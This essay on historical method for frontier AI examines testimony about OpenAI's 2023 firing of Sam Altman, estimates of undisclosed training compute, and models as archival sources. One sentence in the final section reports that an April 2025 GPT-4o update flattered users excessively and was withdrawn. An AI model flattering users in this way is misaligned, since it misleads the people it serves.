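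Two books followed in May 2025: *The Optimist*, by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, and *Empire of AI*, by Karen Hao, who had reported from OpenAI's office in 2019. Hao drew on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Altman said before publication that he had taken part in Hagey's book, and he did not take part in Hao's. Access can make an author gentler, but Hagey's account of the firing is not flattering to Altman.

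*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, lists several of the board's grievances. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He did not tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

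The sworn evidence comes last, although much of it was recorded before the trial. Toner, McCauley and Murati gave depositions in 2025, parts of which became public in January 2026, and the jurors in Musk v. Altman heard the three on video in May 2026. 凤凰网科技 dates Murati's testimony to April 2026, while Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) describes the court playing it on 6 May. A historian needs the date of the recording because it limits what she could have known about the other witnesses' evidence. Sutskever and Altman testified in person on 11 and 12 May.

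### Sutskever's deposition

Lawyers had already questioned Sutskever in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. Much of the session concerned a 52-page memo about Altman that Sutskever had sent to the three independent directors before the firing. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. When Steven Molo, who represented Musk, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination."

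He testified that the independent directors had asked for the memo after hearing his concerns, but he could not remember which of them had asked, or when. He first said it was "most likely" D'Angelo, then that it was either D'Angelo or all three together. The only detail he gave was that D'Angelo had asked whether he had screenshots. D'Angelo stayed on the board after Altman returned and could presumably say who asked and when.

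Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he feared that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions with the directors. He used self-deleting email to prevent leaks, but the memo survived, and two years later lawyers on both sides had copies. Sutskever had written a similar memo about Brockman and said that his lawyers had a copy. Molo complained that nobody had given it to him. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Molo's side had known about it and never asked for it.

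Reporters differ on how much of the Altman memo is public. NetEase wrote that Sutskever "submitted" it with his deposition, but in the transcript Molo produces it as Exhibit 19, and Sutskever's lawyer starts collecting the copies at the end of the day. The parties had agreed to return their copies within three days, and the lawyer had marked the whole session for attorneys' eyes only. The published transcript includes the passages that lawyers read aloud and their descriptions of several sections. At trial Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo, but that didn't make all 52 pages public. Until a complete copy turns up in the court's files, historians should cite the transcript for any quotation. "Exhibit 19" is the memo's number at the deposition, and trial exhibits are numbered separately.

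The published transcript is incomplete, jumping from page 132 to 166 and from 169 to 300. The second gap comes just after Molo asks why the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman, so Sutskever's answer is missing.

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then asked where the memo's claims had come from. Sutskever had already said that he got most or all of the screenshots from Murati. He now added that several of the claims also came from her and that he had not checked them:

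- He had written that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Murati had told him this, and was passing on a conversation with Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap. (Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman.)
- He had included an unfavourable claim about Brockman's departure from an earlier job. Murati was again the source, and he did not ask Brockman.
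- He had accused Altman of lying about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of the model, needed approval from the company's deployment safety board. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the company lawyer whose opinion was in question, and did not know whether the model had in fact gone through the safety board.

Asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to some of them, but he did not recall any discussion of doing so. He told Eddy he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

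OpenAI's lawyers wanted these admissions, but the admissions do not make the memo worthless. A genuine screenshot still records what somebody wrote, whoever passed it on, but Murati chose which ones to pass on. Some of the memo also rests on what Sutskever saw firsthand, such as his complaint that Altman had told him and his colleague Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

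### How many witnesses there really are

The claim about GPT-4 Turbo shows how one person's account can end up in several sources. It was in Sutskever's memo, and Murati described it in her deposition. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board. At the trial, Molo gave David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, a stronger version in which Altman had released the model without a safety review. Schizer said that no board should tolerate such conduct (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was an expert witness, paid $1,500 an hour to give opinions on facts that Molo asked him to assume, so his testimony was not evidence of whether it had happened.

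As far as the public evidence shows, only Murati can speak directly about what Altman told her, though a reader who met the claim in all of these places might count four sources. Kwon could say whether he gave the advice, and the safety board's files should show whether it reviewed the model. The earlier claim about the three changes to GPT-4 is separate, since it concerns what Altman told the directors in 2022 and does not depend on Murati's screenshots.

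The two executives Toner mentioned were probably Sutskever and Murati. If so, their complaints were less independent than they must have seemed to the directors, because Sutskever relied on Murati for much of his evidence.

Toner and McCauley also knew first-hand what Altman had and hadn't told the board about ChatGPT's launch and the Startup Fund. In her deposition, McCauley described "repeated crisis events" stemming from his behaviour and real doubts about whether the board could trust what he said. A historian could therefore set aside everything from Murati and still have evidence for the board's complaint about candour. But McCauley's evidence about Altman and Brockman's reported calls to employees is second-hand, because she testified only that the directors had heard reports of the two men phoning them and calling the firing "an evil coup".

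Murati is the hardest witness to assess because she supplied evidence against Altman and then helped to bring him back. 中国企业家杂志 reports that she was the first to sign the employees' letter. Field's article for The Verge, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, found that Murati's documents mostly confused her own story. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. Murati gave a more favourable account of her role at a conference in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly.

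Both could be right. A person may distrust a chief executive and also think that firing him will destroy the company. Sutskever gave much the same reason for signing the letter. But Murati was explaining her conduct two and a half years later, when she knew that OpenAI had survived. The texts she exchanged with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, between 17 and 21 November are better evidence of what she wanted at the time.

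### Sorting the claims

In the table below, a claim is established if records from the time support it or if witnesses with opposing interests agree on it. A claim is probable if it has good but narrower support and no serious evidence against it. It is disputed if people in a position to know contradict one another, and unknown if nobody has committed to an answer.

| Claim | Standing | Reason |
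|---|---|---|
| The board fired Altman on 17 November and agreed to rehire him on the 21st | Established | OpenAI published both decisions, and nobody involved denies them |
| The directors had stopped trusting Altman | Established | They announced it at the time, three of the four later testified to it, and their successors' lawyers agreed |
| The board acted fast and without a full inquiry | Established | WilmerHale found this, and Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, called the process "rushed" |
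| Murati supplied most of the memo's screenshots | Probable | Sutskever said so under oath, though he was vague about how many |
| No single incident caused the firing | Probable | Toner described "a pattern of behavior", which fits McCauley's account and WilmerHale's |
| Altman deceived the board and colleagues | Disputed | Four witnesses said under oath that he had lied or misled people, and he rejected this under oath |
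| Safety was one of the reasons | Disputed | WilmerHale ruled out product safety, but some of the directors' complaints concerned safety approvals |
| Who asked for the memo | Unknown | Sutskever named D'Angelo but was not sure |
| Who first suggested a merger with Anthropic that weekend | Unknown | Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other |

The board's phrase "deliberative review process" is hard to reconcile with the third row, but WilmerHale found that the announcement accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. The directors may have deliberated for weeks about whether to remove Altman but done little to check the evidence. In that case, they could fairly call the process deliberative, though "review" somewhat overstated what they did.

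The dispute about safety may be partly about words. A director who catches the chief executive giving wrong information about a safety approval could call that a problem of trust or of safety. WilmerHale's summary seems to treat it as a problem of trust. Toner would probably say that the board needed accurate information because it was responsible for safety. Neither version means that the directors thought a particular product was about to hurt somebody.

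On whether Altman lied, The Mendocino Voice reports that Molo read him the names of Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley and asked whether he agreed with their assessments. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He also told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." These are general denials, and a historian would learn more from his answer to each specific allegation. Whether Altman lied is too broad a question, but minutes or emails could show whether he told the directors in 2022 that a committee had approved three changes to GPT-4.

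There is good evidence for the merger proposal, but how it began is unclear. Sutskever testified that he had been on a call with Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The Information had reported merger talks that same week. Sutskever recalled Toner as the most supportive director and himself as "very unhappy". He took part in the call, so it is well supported, but his ranking of the others' enthusiasm is his own impression of people he opposed.

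### The letter about Q*

On 22 November 2023, the day after the board agreed to Altman's return, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Its two unnamed sources said the letter was one of several factors in the board's decision. They linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who reportedly wrote it did not respond.

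This report contains at least four claims. The first, that the project existed, is close to established. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" in an interview that month, and Reuters later reported that Q* had become Strawberry, the project that led to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. The second, that researchers wrote a letter, still rests on two anonymous sources. The third, that the directors received it, is disputed, because a source soon told The Verge that they had not. The fourth, that the letter contributed to the firing, is improbable.

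WilmerHale's finding about safety and the pace of development counts against the fourth claim, though a sceptic could discount it because OpenAI's new board chose the investigators. The directors' later accounts are stronger evidence. Investors were calling the directors reckless, and a written warning from OpenAI's own researchers would have been an excellent defence, but Toner and McCauley have attributed the firing to Altman's conduct. Confidentiality might have kept them from describing the research, but it is unlikely to have kept them from mentioning that staff had warned them.

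One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to staff, which seemed to confirm the story. A spokesperson replied that Murati had sent the message to alert staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. If that is right, Reuters' own questions had prompted the message, and it does not confirm the story. Hundreds of articles then repeated the story, and by the following week a reader could easily have thought it well supported.

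### Interviewing people from the labs

Sutskever gave his deposition less than two years after the firing and had already forgotten much. He could not say which directors had left the board in 2023, although he had been waiting for its balance to change, and he could not confirm the month he himself had left OpenAI. Some of this may be caution, since "I don't remember" is a safe answer under oath. But the gaps suggest that historians should interview witnesses within months if they can, and again later about what they could not say while still employed.

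Repeated interviews also show how an account shifts. At the deposition, Sutskever said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible. After the trial session in May 2026, Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had collected evidence for about a year, while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he had been thinking about his concerns for about that long. The difference matters because having doubts for a year is fairly ordinary in a company, but gathering evidence for that long amounts to a campaign. The trial transcript should show whether Sutskever changed his story or reporters condensed what he said.

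An interviewer should ask for documents by name, as the argument over the Brockman memo shows. People who won't hand over a file will sometimes read from it or confirm its date. It also helps to ask "How do you know?" about every important statement. The directors could have asked Sutskever this in 2023. Eddy later did little more than that for part of an evening, and the answers changed how much weight Sutskever's memo deserves.

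Her other questions are a worse model. She asked Sutskever whether he recalled Toner telling employees that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. He did, but said that Toner had made the remark in a meeting with executives and had put it even more directly. The wording in the transcript is therefore mostly the lawyer's. Eddy complained that Musk's lawyers had shown the witness documents with passages already highlighted. An interviewer who wants to know what somebody remembers should let them talk first and show them documents afterwards.

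Interviewers should record each witness's interests alongside the testimony. Sutskever held OpenAI shares that had gained value since he left, thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, and ran a rival company. At the deposition, he refused on his lawyer's instructions to say what the shares were worth. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he was one of the largest known individual shareholders by the end of the trial. These interests conflicted. His shares gave him a reason to protect OpenAI, but he still confirmed under oath what he had written about its chief executive, which makes that part of his evidence more credible. His admission that he had checked so little is credible because it embarrassed him.

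Some people cannot talk freely. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to employees' shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual.

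This creates a selection effect in public testimony from before May 2024. The former employees who criticised OpenAI publicly then were disproportionately those who had refused to sign, had nothing to lose, or spoke anonymously. The silence of the others is very weak evidence of what they thought. Historians should therefore treat interviews from before and after the release separately, and note what each person had signed and whether the company had released them. Ordinary confidentiality duties continued, so a former employee might be free to call a decision foolish but not to describe the meeting that led to it.

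In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning about the dangers of advanced AI. Burga (2024) covered the letter for TIME in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. The signatories asked the companies not to enforce agreements that stop people from raising concerns about risk. Several signed anonymously, which is some evidence that they did not feel free to speak openly.

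Staff can also fall silent without any contract. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a 2026 letter to OpenAI's oversight committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company had fired them from its safety and alignment work the week before, and that communications about the firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The three were disputing their dismissals, so they had a reason to describe the mood as bad, but an interviewer who meets sudden reluctance among OpenAI's safety staff after that date should still consider fear as an explanation. One remedy is to agree in writing to keep the recording closed for a set number of years, provided the interviewer explains that a court could still subpoena it.

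### Memoirs, books and oral histories

A narrative book usually combines many interviews into one smooth account, and the reader can't tell which witness supplied which sentence. The deposition allows a check on this kind of account. Eddy read Sutskever two sentences about the firing from an article by Hagey, published shortly before her book, for which Sutskever had not spoken to her. Sutskever confirmed the first, that he had been waiting until the board's make-up would allow Altman's replacement. Asked about the second, that he had expected employees to cheer, he said he had expected them to have no strong feelings either way.

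Two sentences are a tiny sample, but the pattern is common. Hagey was right about a plan he must have discussed with others and less accurate about what went on in his head. Historians can rely on such books for the order of events and who was present, but should be more careful with emotions and dialogue. Hao, for example, describes a video call in which Sutskever tells Altman, who is in a Las Vegas hotel, that the board has fired him, and Altman asks how he can help. Several people were on the call, so other witnesses could confirm the words. Authors could make their books far more useful by depositing their recordings and notes in an archive, with a date for opening them.

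Memoirs at least come from a named witness, but that witness has had years to reshape the story. A memoir is most useful where its author admits a mistake or gives a detail that other people's records can confirm.

*The Scaling Era* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with Gavin Leech, is closer to a primary source. It arranges excerpts from Patel's interviews with researchers, executives and outside thinkers by subject, covering the years from 2019 to 2025. Patel prepares thoroughly and asks technical questions, so his guests explain why they believed that larger models would keep improving, before anyone knew how their predictions would turn out. This makes the interviews valuable to historians of ideas. The full episodes are better to cite because they preserve the questions and the order of the conversation.

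Podcast interviews are much weaker evidence about decisions. Patel interviewed Sutskever in March 2023. Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about Altman's removal since about the end of 2022, but he gave no hint of this in the interview, which was about research and the future of AI. His silence is unsurprising, but a historian using only the interview would think that OpenAI's leaders had no serious quarrel.

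Patel's guests are also mostly people whose opinions already attract an audience. He rarely interviews the engineers who keep the chips running, recruiters, lawyers, contractors, or researchers whose projects lost out on computing power, and he almost never interviews people who label data. Hao's book includes some of these perspectives, since she interviewed Kenyan workers who had filtered disturbing text for OpenAI.

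Formal oral history collections, such as those of the Computer History Museum in California and the Charles Babbage Institute in Minnesota, work more slowly. An interviewer may spend many hours on one person's whole career, and the archive keeps the recording with a transcript that the person has usually had a chance to correct. People can fix names and dates this way, but they can also remove their most candid remarks, so the original recording is worth keeping. These collections have traditionally favoured well-known people near the end of their careers. Applied to frontier AI, that approach would mean starting decades late and beginning with the founders, although the witnesses to November 2023 also include less famous people, such as an assistant who arranged the calls and the staff who passed the letter round for signatures.

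## Estimating undisclosed training runs from outside evidence

Interviews are a poor source for quantities. A researcher may remember for years who wanted a bigger model, but probably won't remember its exact size, and may have signed an agreement not to disclose it. Outsiders estimate the size of a training run from the few facts that leak or that a company cannot hide. Many of the best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group whose database covers more than 3,700 models. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

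### Two formulas

The first method counts the arithmetic. A model reads its training data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the computer uses every parameter (roughly, every weight) once. That takes two operations, because the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. After the model has predicted the next token, the computer works backwards through the network to find out how to improve it. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds four operations per parameter and makes six in total:

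training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives this reasoning and treats the result as a rule of thumb. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, so one counts only their active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) does in comparing the training compute of open models.

The second method starts from the hardware:

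training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they ran) by 3,600 seconds per hour, the chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak it reached. Chips never reach their advertised peak, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page on its methods, puts the usual share for large runs at 30–50%. The peak depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. For the H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, NVIDIA gives 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one, so a wrong guess about the format changes the estimate by a factor of two.

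Epoch AI prefers the first method when it has the figures, because outsiders using the second usually have to guess the share of peak. In one analysis, it had that share for only 22 models.

### A check on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, to try both methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

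6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the total in the paper, but the match proves little, since Meta probably used the same formula.

For the second method, Meta's model card, a short technical summary published with the weights, lists 30.84 million H100 hours. According to the paper, the chips achieved 38–43% of their peak, depending on the stage of training. At 40%:

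(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second estimate is about 16% higher than the first, probably in part because of idle time. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports 466 interruptions over 54 days, most of them from faulty hardware, and says only that useful training took up more than 90% of the time. If the chips were idle for 10% of the GPU hours listed on the model card, the second estimate falls to about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

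The first estimate is also slightly too low, because the factor of six leaves out attention, the step in which the model weighs the tokens in a passage against one another. NVIDIA's benchmarking guide for this model gives 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a passage of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the formula does. This correction raises the first estimate to 4.1 × 10^25. Meta also trained the model on about 800 billion tokens in longer passages, apparently on top of the 15.6 trillion, which would add at least 5% more.

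These corrections are large enough to explain the gap, though outsiders can't tell how much each one contributed. It is also unclear whether the hours on the card include the later training that taught the model to follow instructions. The two methods are less independent than they look, because engineers calculate the share of peak by counting the model's operations.

Copying errors can matter as much as the choice of method. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that Meta had used 16.55 trillion tokens and 39.3 million GPU hours. The token count is the amount Meta had calculated from small-scale experiments to be best for a model with 402 billion parameters, and the hours are the total for all three sizes of Llama 3.1. Using these figures would inflate an estimate based on tokens by 6% and one based on GPU hours by 27%.

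### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without giving its size or training compute. Epoch AI had better evidence about the computers than about the model, so it estimated the cost of the run from the number of chips, the days they ran and the hourly price of renting one. The table uses Epoch AI's ranges for chips and days, adds its usual range for the share of peak performance the chips achieved, and assumes the 16-bit format. Epoch AI's low and high values are 10th and 90th percentiles, so it sees a 10% chance that the true figure is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above.

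| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Share of peak achieved | 30% | 39% | 50% |
| Resulting FLOP | 0.9 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 7.0 × 10^26 |

The bottom row makes the uncertainty look larger than it is, because the three inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high. If they vary independently, the true figure has an 80% chance of being between about 1.4 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26. At Epoch AI's rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, the middle values give a cost of about $390 million.

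Epoch AI uses another method for models about which it knows even less. It takes models with known training compute, fits a curve relating compute to scores on each public test, and reads off how much compute a new model's scores would normally require. To check the method, Epoch AI left out some of the known models and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low, and for a DeepSeek model it gave more than four times the true figure. Developers also learn to get better scores from the same compute, so an old curve will overestimate a new model's compute. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models.

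For GPT-4.5, the estimate from test scores is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the middle estimate in the table. OpenAI may have used fewer chips than Epoch AI supposed, or the model may have gained less from its compute than the curve predicts. Averaging the two figures would hide a discrepancy that a historian ought to investigate.

Evidence on the newest models is even thinner. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable estimates for recent models. It speculates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, took 10^27 FLOP to train, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute.

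### Buildings, power and money

The number of chips in the GPT-4.5 estimate came partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Such images show when a building went up and how much cooling equipment stands beside it. Epoch AI also uses permit data to follow the construction and power use of large sites. To get from power to chips, one can rearrange the formula on its methods page:

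power ≈ chips × watts per chip × 1.82 × 1.08

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Multiplying that by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, and by 1.08 to cover cooling and other losses, gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so a site with 100 megawatts could run about 73,000 of them. But a permit normally gives a maximum, and a company may apply for power years before it installs the machines. Neither a permit nor a photograph can show which model the chips were training.

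Companies sometimes disclose their power capacity themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the later figure into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If every chip were an H100, the formula above would give only about 1.4 million. Epoch AI's estimate is higher because newer chips do more computation per watt, so it depends on the assumed mix of chips. It also covers all of OpenAI's computing, including answering users' questions. Epoch AI notes that a lab with a million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

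Financial documents cover more companies, and a supplier's filings can reveal what a customer spends. When SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that Anthropic would pay nearly $1.25 billion a month to rent its computers, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the figures to Techopedia. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through a leak to the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified the leak. The accounts show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

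Audited accounts are much better evidence than the projections that companies show investors, but their categories rarely match the ones a historian needs. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025. Epoch AI takes this figure to mean all compute for research and development, which is reasonable but remains an interpretation.

### Experiments and final runs

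Epoch AI's GPT-4.5 figures were part of a larger estimate, published in 2025, of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. Press reports, based on documents investors had seen in September 2024, gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, which meant OpenAI had used $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and, with training, $5 billion for research and development.

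Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Together, these runs cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI had not released.

The accounting assumption could be wrong, but that would barely change the conclusion. Spreading the research cost over four years would lower the final runs' share of spending to about 7%, and counting only the $1 billion in the documents would raise it to 12%. Even if the final runs cost twice Epoch AI's estimate, they would account for only about a fifth of the spending. A more serious weakness is that the spending figures included a projection for the last quarter of 2024.

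Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, later provided a check when they published their compute spending to sell shares in Hong Kong. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's research and development compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. All of these percentages are shares of spending. Researchers' experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

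A history built around released models would explain what about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute was used for. Some of the rest must have gone to experiments that shaped those models, but the spending figures don't show which ones.

### What the arithmetic cannot recover

OpenAI's $5 billion includes failed runs, but the total doesn't show how many there were or what went wrong. Journalists have reported that a run in mid-2023, known inside the company as Arrakis, went so slowly that researchers changed the design of the model they were planning. The journalists' information came from people who knew about the run, and nobody could have worked it out from a power bill. In principle, an outsider might spot wasted work if a company used many more chip-hours than its finished model needed. This would be hard, because ordinary idle time and an approximate formula can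 account for a gap of 16%, as with Llama 3.1.

A FLOP count also doesn't show what data a model was trained on. Meta's final mixture was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English, but training the same model on any other 15.6 trillion tokens would have given the same count. Even Meta's percentages are a summary, because the team changed the mixture during the run, adding mathematics, recent web pages and non-English text and cutting data it had come to think was poor. For a closed model, outsiders often can't even work out the model's size and the number of training tokens separately, since a model half as large trained on twice as many tokens gives the same total.

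The reasons for a developer's choice are harder to establish than the amount of compute it used. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got more from improving the later stages of training on a smaller model, and that competition left it no time to do the same with a larger one. This explanation is plausible and fits the public evidence. But a smaller model is also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know how much this influenced the decision. The estimates support the claim that GPT-5 used less compute, but they would be the same whichever reason persuaded OpenAI's managers.

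Meta's decisions are easier to reconstruct because the company published some of its reasons. It chose a standard design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. It settled on 405 billion parameters because its experiments had pointed to about 402 billion and suggested that small differences would hardly matter. A FLOP estimate would not have revealed either reason. However, Meta wrote these explanations for publication, and its internal planning documents might add others.

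### Stating a range

An estimate should include a range, the probability that the true figure lies within it, and the method used. It also needs a date, because Epoch AI revises its figures as evidence appears. The historian should say what the figure covers, since "training compute" may or may not include the later stages of training. There is also no agreed rule for counting compute from a larger model that generated some of the training data.

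Epoch AI's confidence labels are a useful start. "Confident" means that Epoch expects the true value to be within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, the label would put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is probably too wide a range. The label describes whichever of a model's compute, size and data is least certain, so it can exaggerate the doubt about compute, and it is safer to cite the inputs to the estimate instead.

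It also helps to check the stated inputs against the calculation. In the main text of their article, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5–20% of their peak during reinforcement learning, but their appendix gives 1–10%. A historian would have to read their published code to see which range they used.

A defensible sentence about GPT-4.5 might read: "OpenAI probably used between 1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the final training run, judging by Epoch AI's 2025 estimates of the number of chips and the length of the run, though the model's test scores suggest a lower figure." Writing only "2.6 × 10^26 FLOP" would imply that somebody had measured it. If OpenAI's job records ever become public, the figure from those records should replace the estimate, and the old range should stay in a note so that later readers can see how accurate it was.

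## Models and agent logs as historical sources

A model is an unusual historical source because researchers can keep testing it long after its developers have forgotten the details. Outsiders can only estimate the size of GPT-4.5, for example, but anyone with its weights could count the parameters in minutes. Such tests are more useful now that labs publish so little about their largest systems. Agent logs are an even newer source, and they matter because agents now do much of the labs' work, often with nobody watching.

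### What a surviving model can show

Someone with GPT-4's weights could rerun the tests in its technical report and compare the scores with the published ones. They could also investigate the mistake that put BIG-bench test tasks in the training data. The BIG-bench files contain a unique string of characters so that developers can find and exclude them. A model that can complete the string has probably trained on some of those files, or on a page that quoted the string.

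A surviving copy of GPT-3 may hold traces of Books1 and Books2, the pirated book datasets that OpenAI deleted. A researcher could give the model the start of an obscure passage and see whether it continued the passage word for word. A long exact match would be strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, though it might have come from a web page rather than from either dataset. A failure would be only weak evidence that the passage was absent, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training data exactly.

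Models are unreliable sources on their own development. A model asked why its developers chose certain data will produce a plausible answer based on whatever its training data contained about AI companies. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, often identified itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training data included ChatGPT's output.

One striking reply is weak evidence of how a model usually behaved. The software normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model calculates, so the same question can get different answers. If a model refuses a request in 30 of 100 attempts, its true refusal rate is probably between 20% and 40%.

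### The parts that have to survive

| Part | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Store the results of training | The model is gone, and retraining on the same data would give a different one |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered pieces and back | The model gets the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |
| Inference code | Applies the weights in the right order | Engineers have to rebuild it from a description, and may not notice small mistakes |
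| System prompt | Gives the company's standing instructions before a conversation starts | The model runs, but may behave differently from the product |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code and open files | An agent cannot repeat its work |
| Hardware | Does the arithmetic | Newer chips can usually replace it, with slight differences in rounding |

A lab can store a model's weights, tokenizer and inference code once, but the system prompt and tools change while the product is on sale, so an archive needs dated copies of them. One product name can also cover several sets of weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. A historian studying that episode would need the weights of the withdrawn version.

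Libraries keep old software usable through emulation, which means building a modern system that runs the old program, or migration, which means converting files to new formats every few years. In *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, Cohen (2026), a historian and university librarian, doubts that either will work for huge models that change constantly and that outsiders can't download. Cohen asks whether anyone will be able to recreate a scholar's AI tools in fifty years, and suspects that even five may be too long. Wiegert (2025), in *Preserving AI*, summarises a similar warning from Thomas Padilla about systems that their owners keep updating privately.

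Their concern is justified for hosted products, which a company runs on its own computers. But if a language model's files survive, it may be easier to get running again than most old software. In 2023 the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a single file of about 700 lines of code that runs Meta's Llama 2. Frontier systems use far more code, but much of it is there to make them fast, and historians don't need that speed.

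### What retirement has already removed

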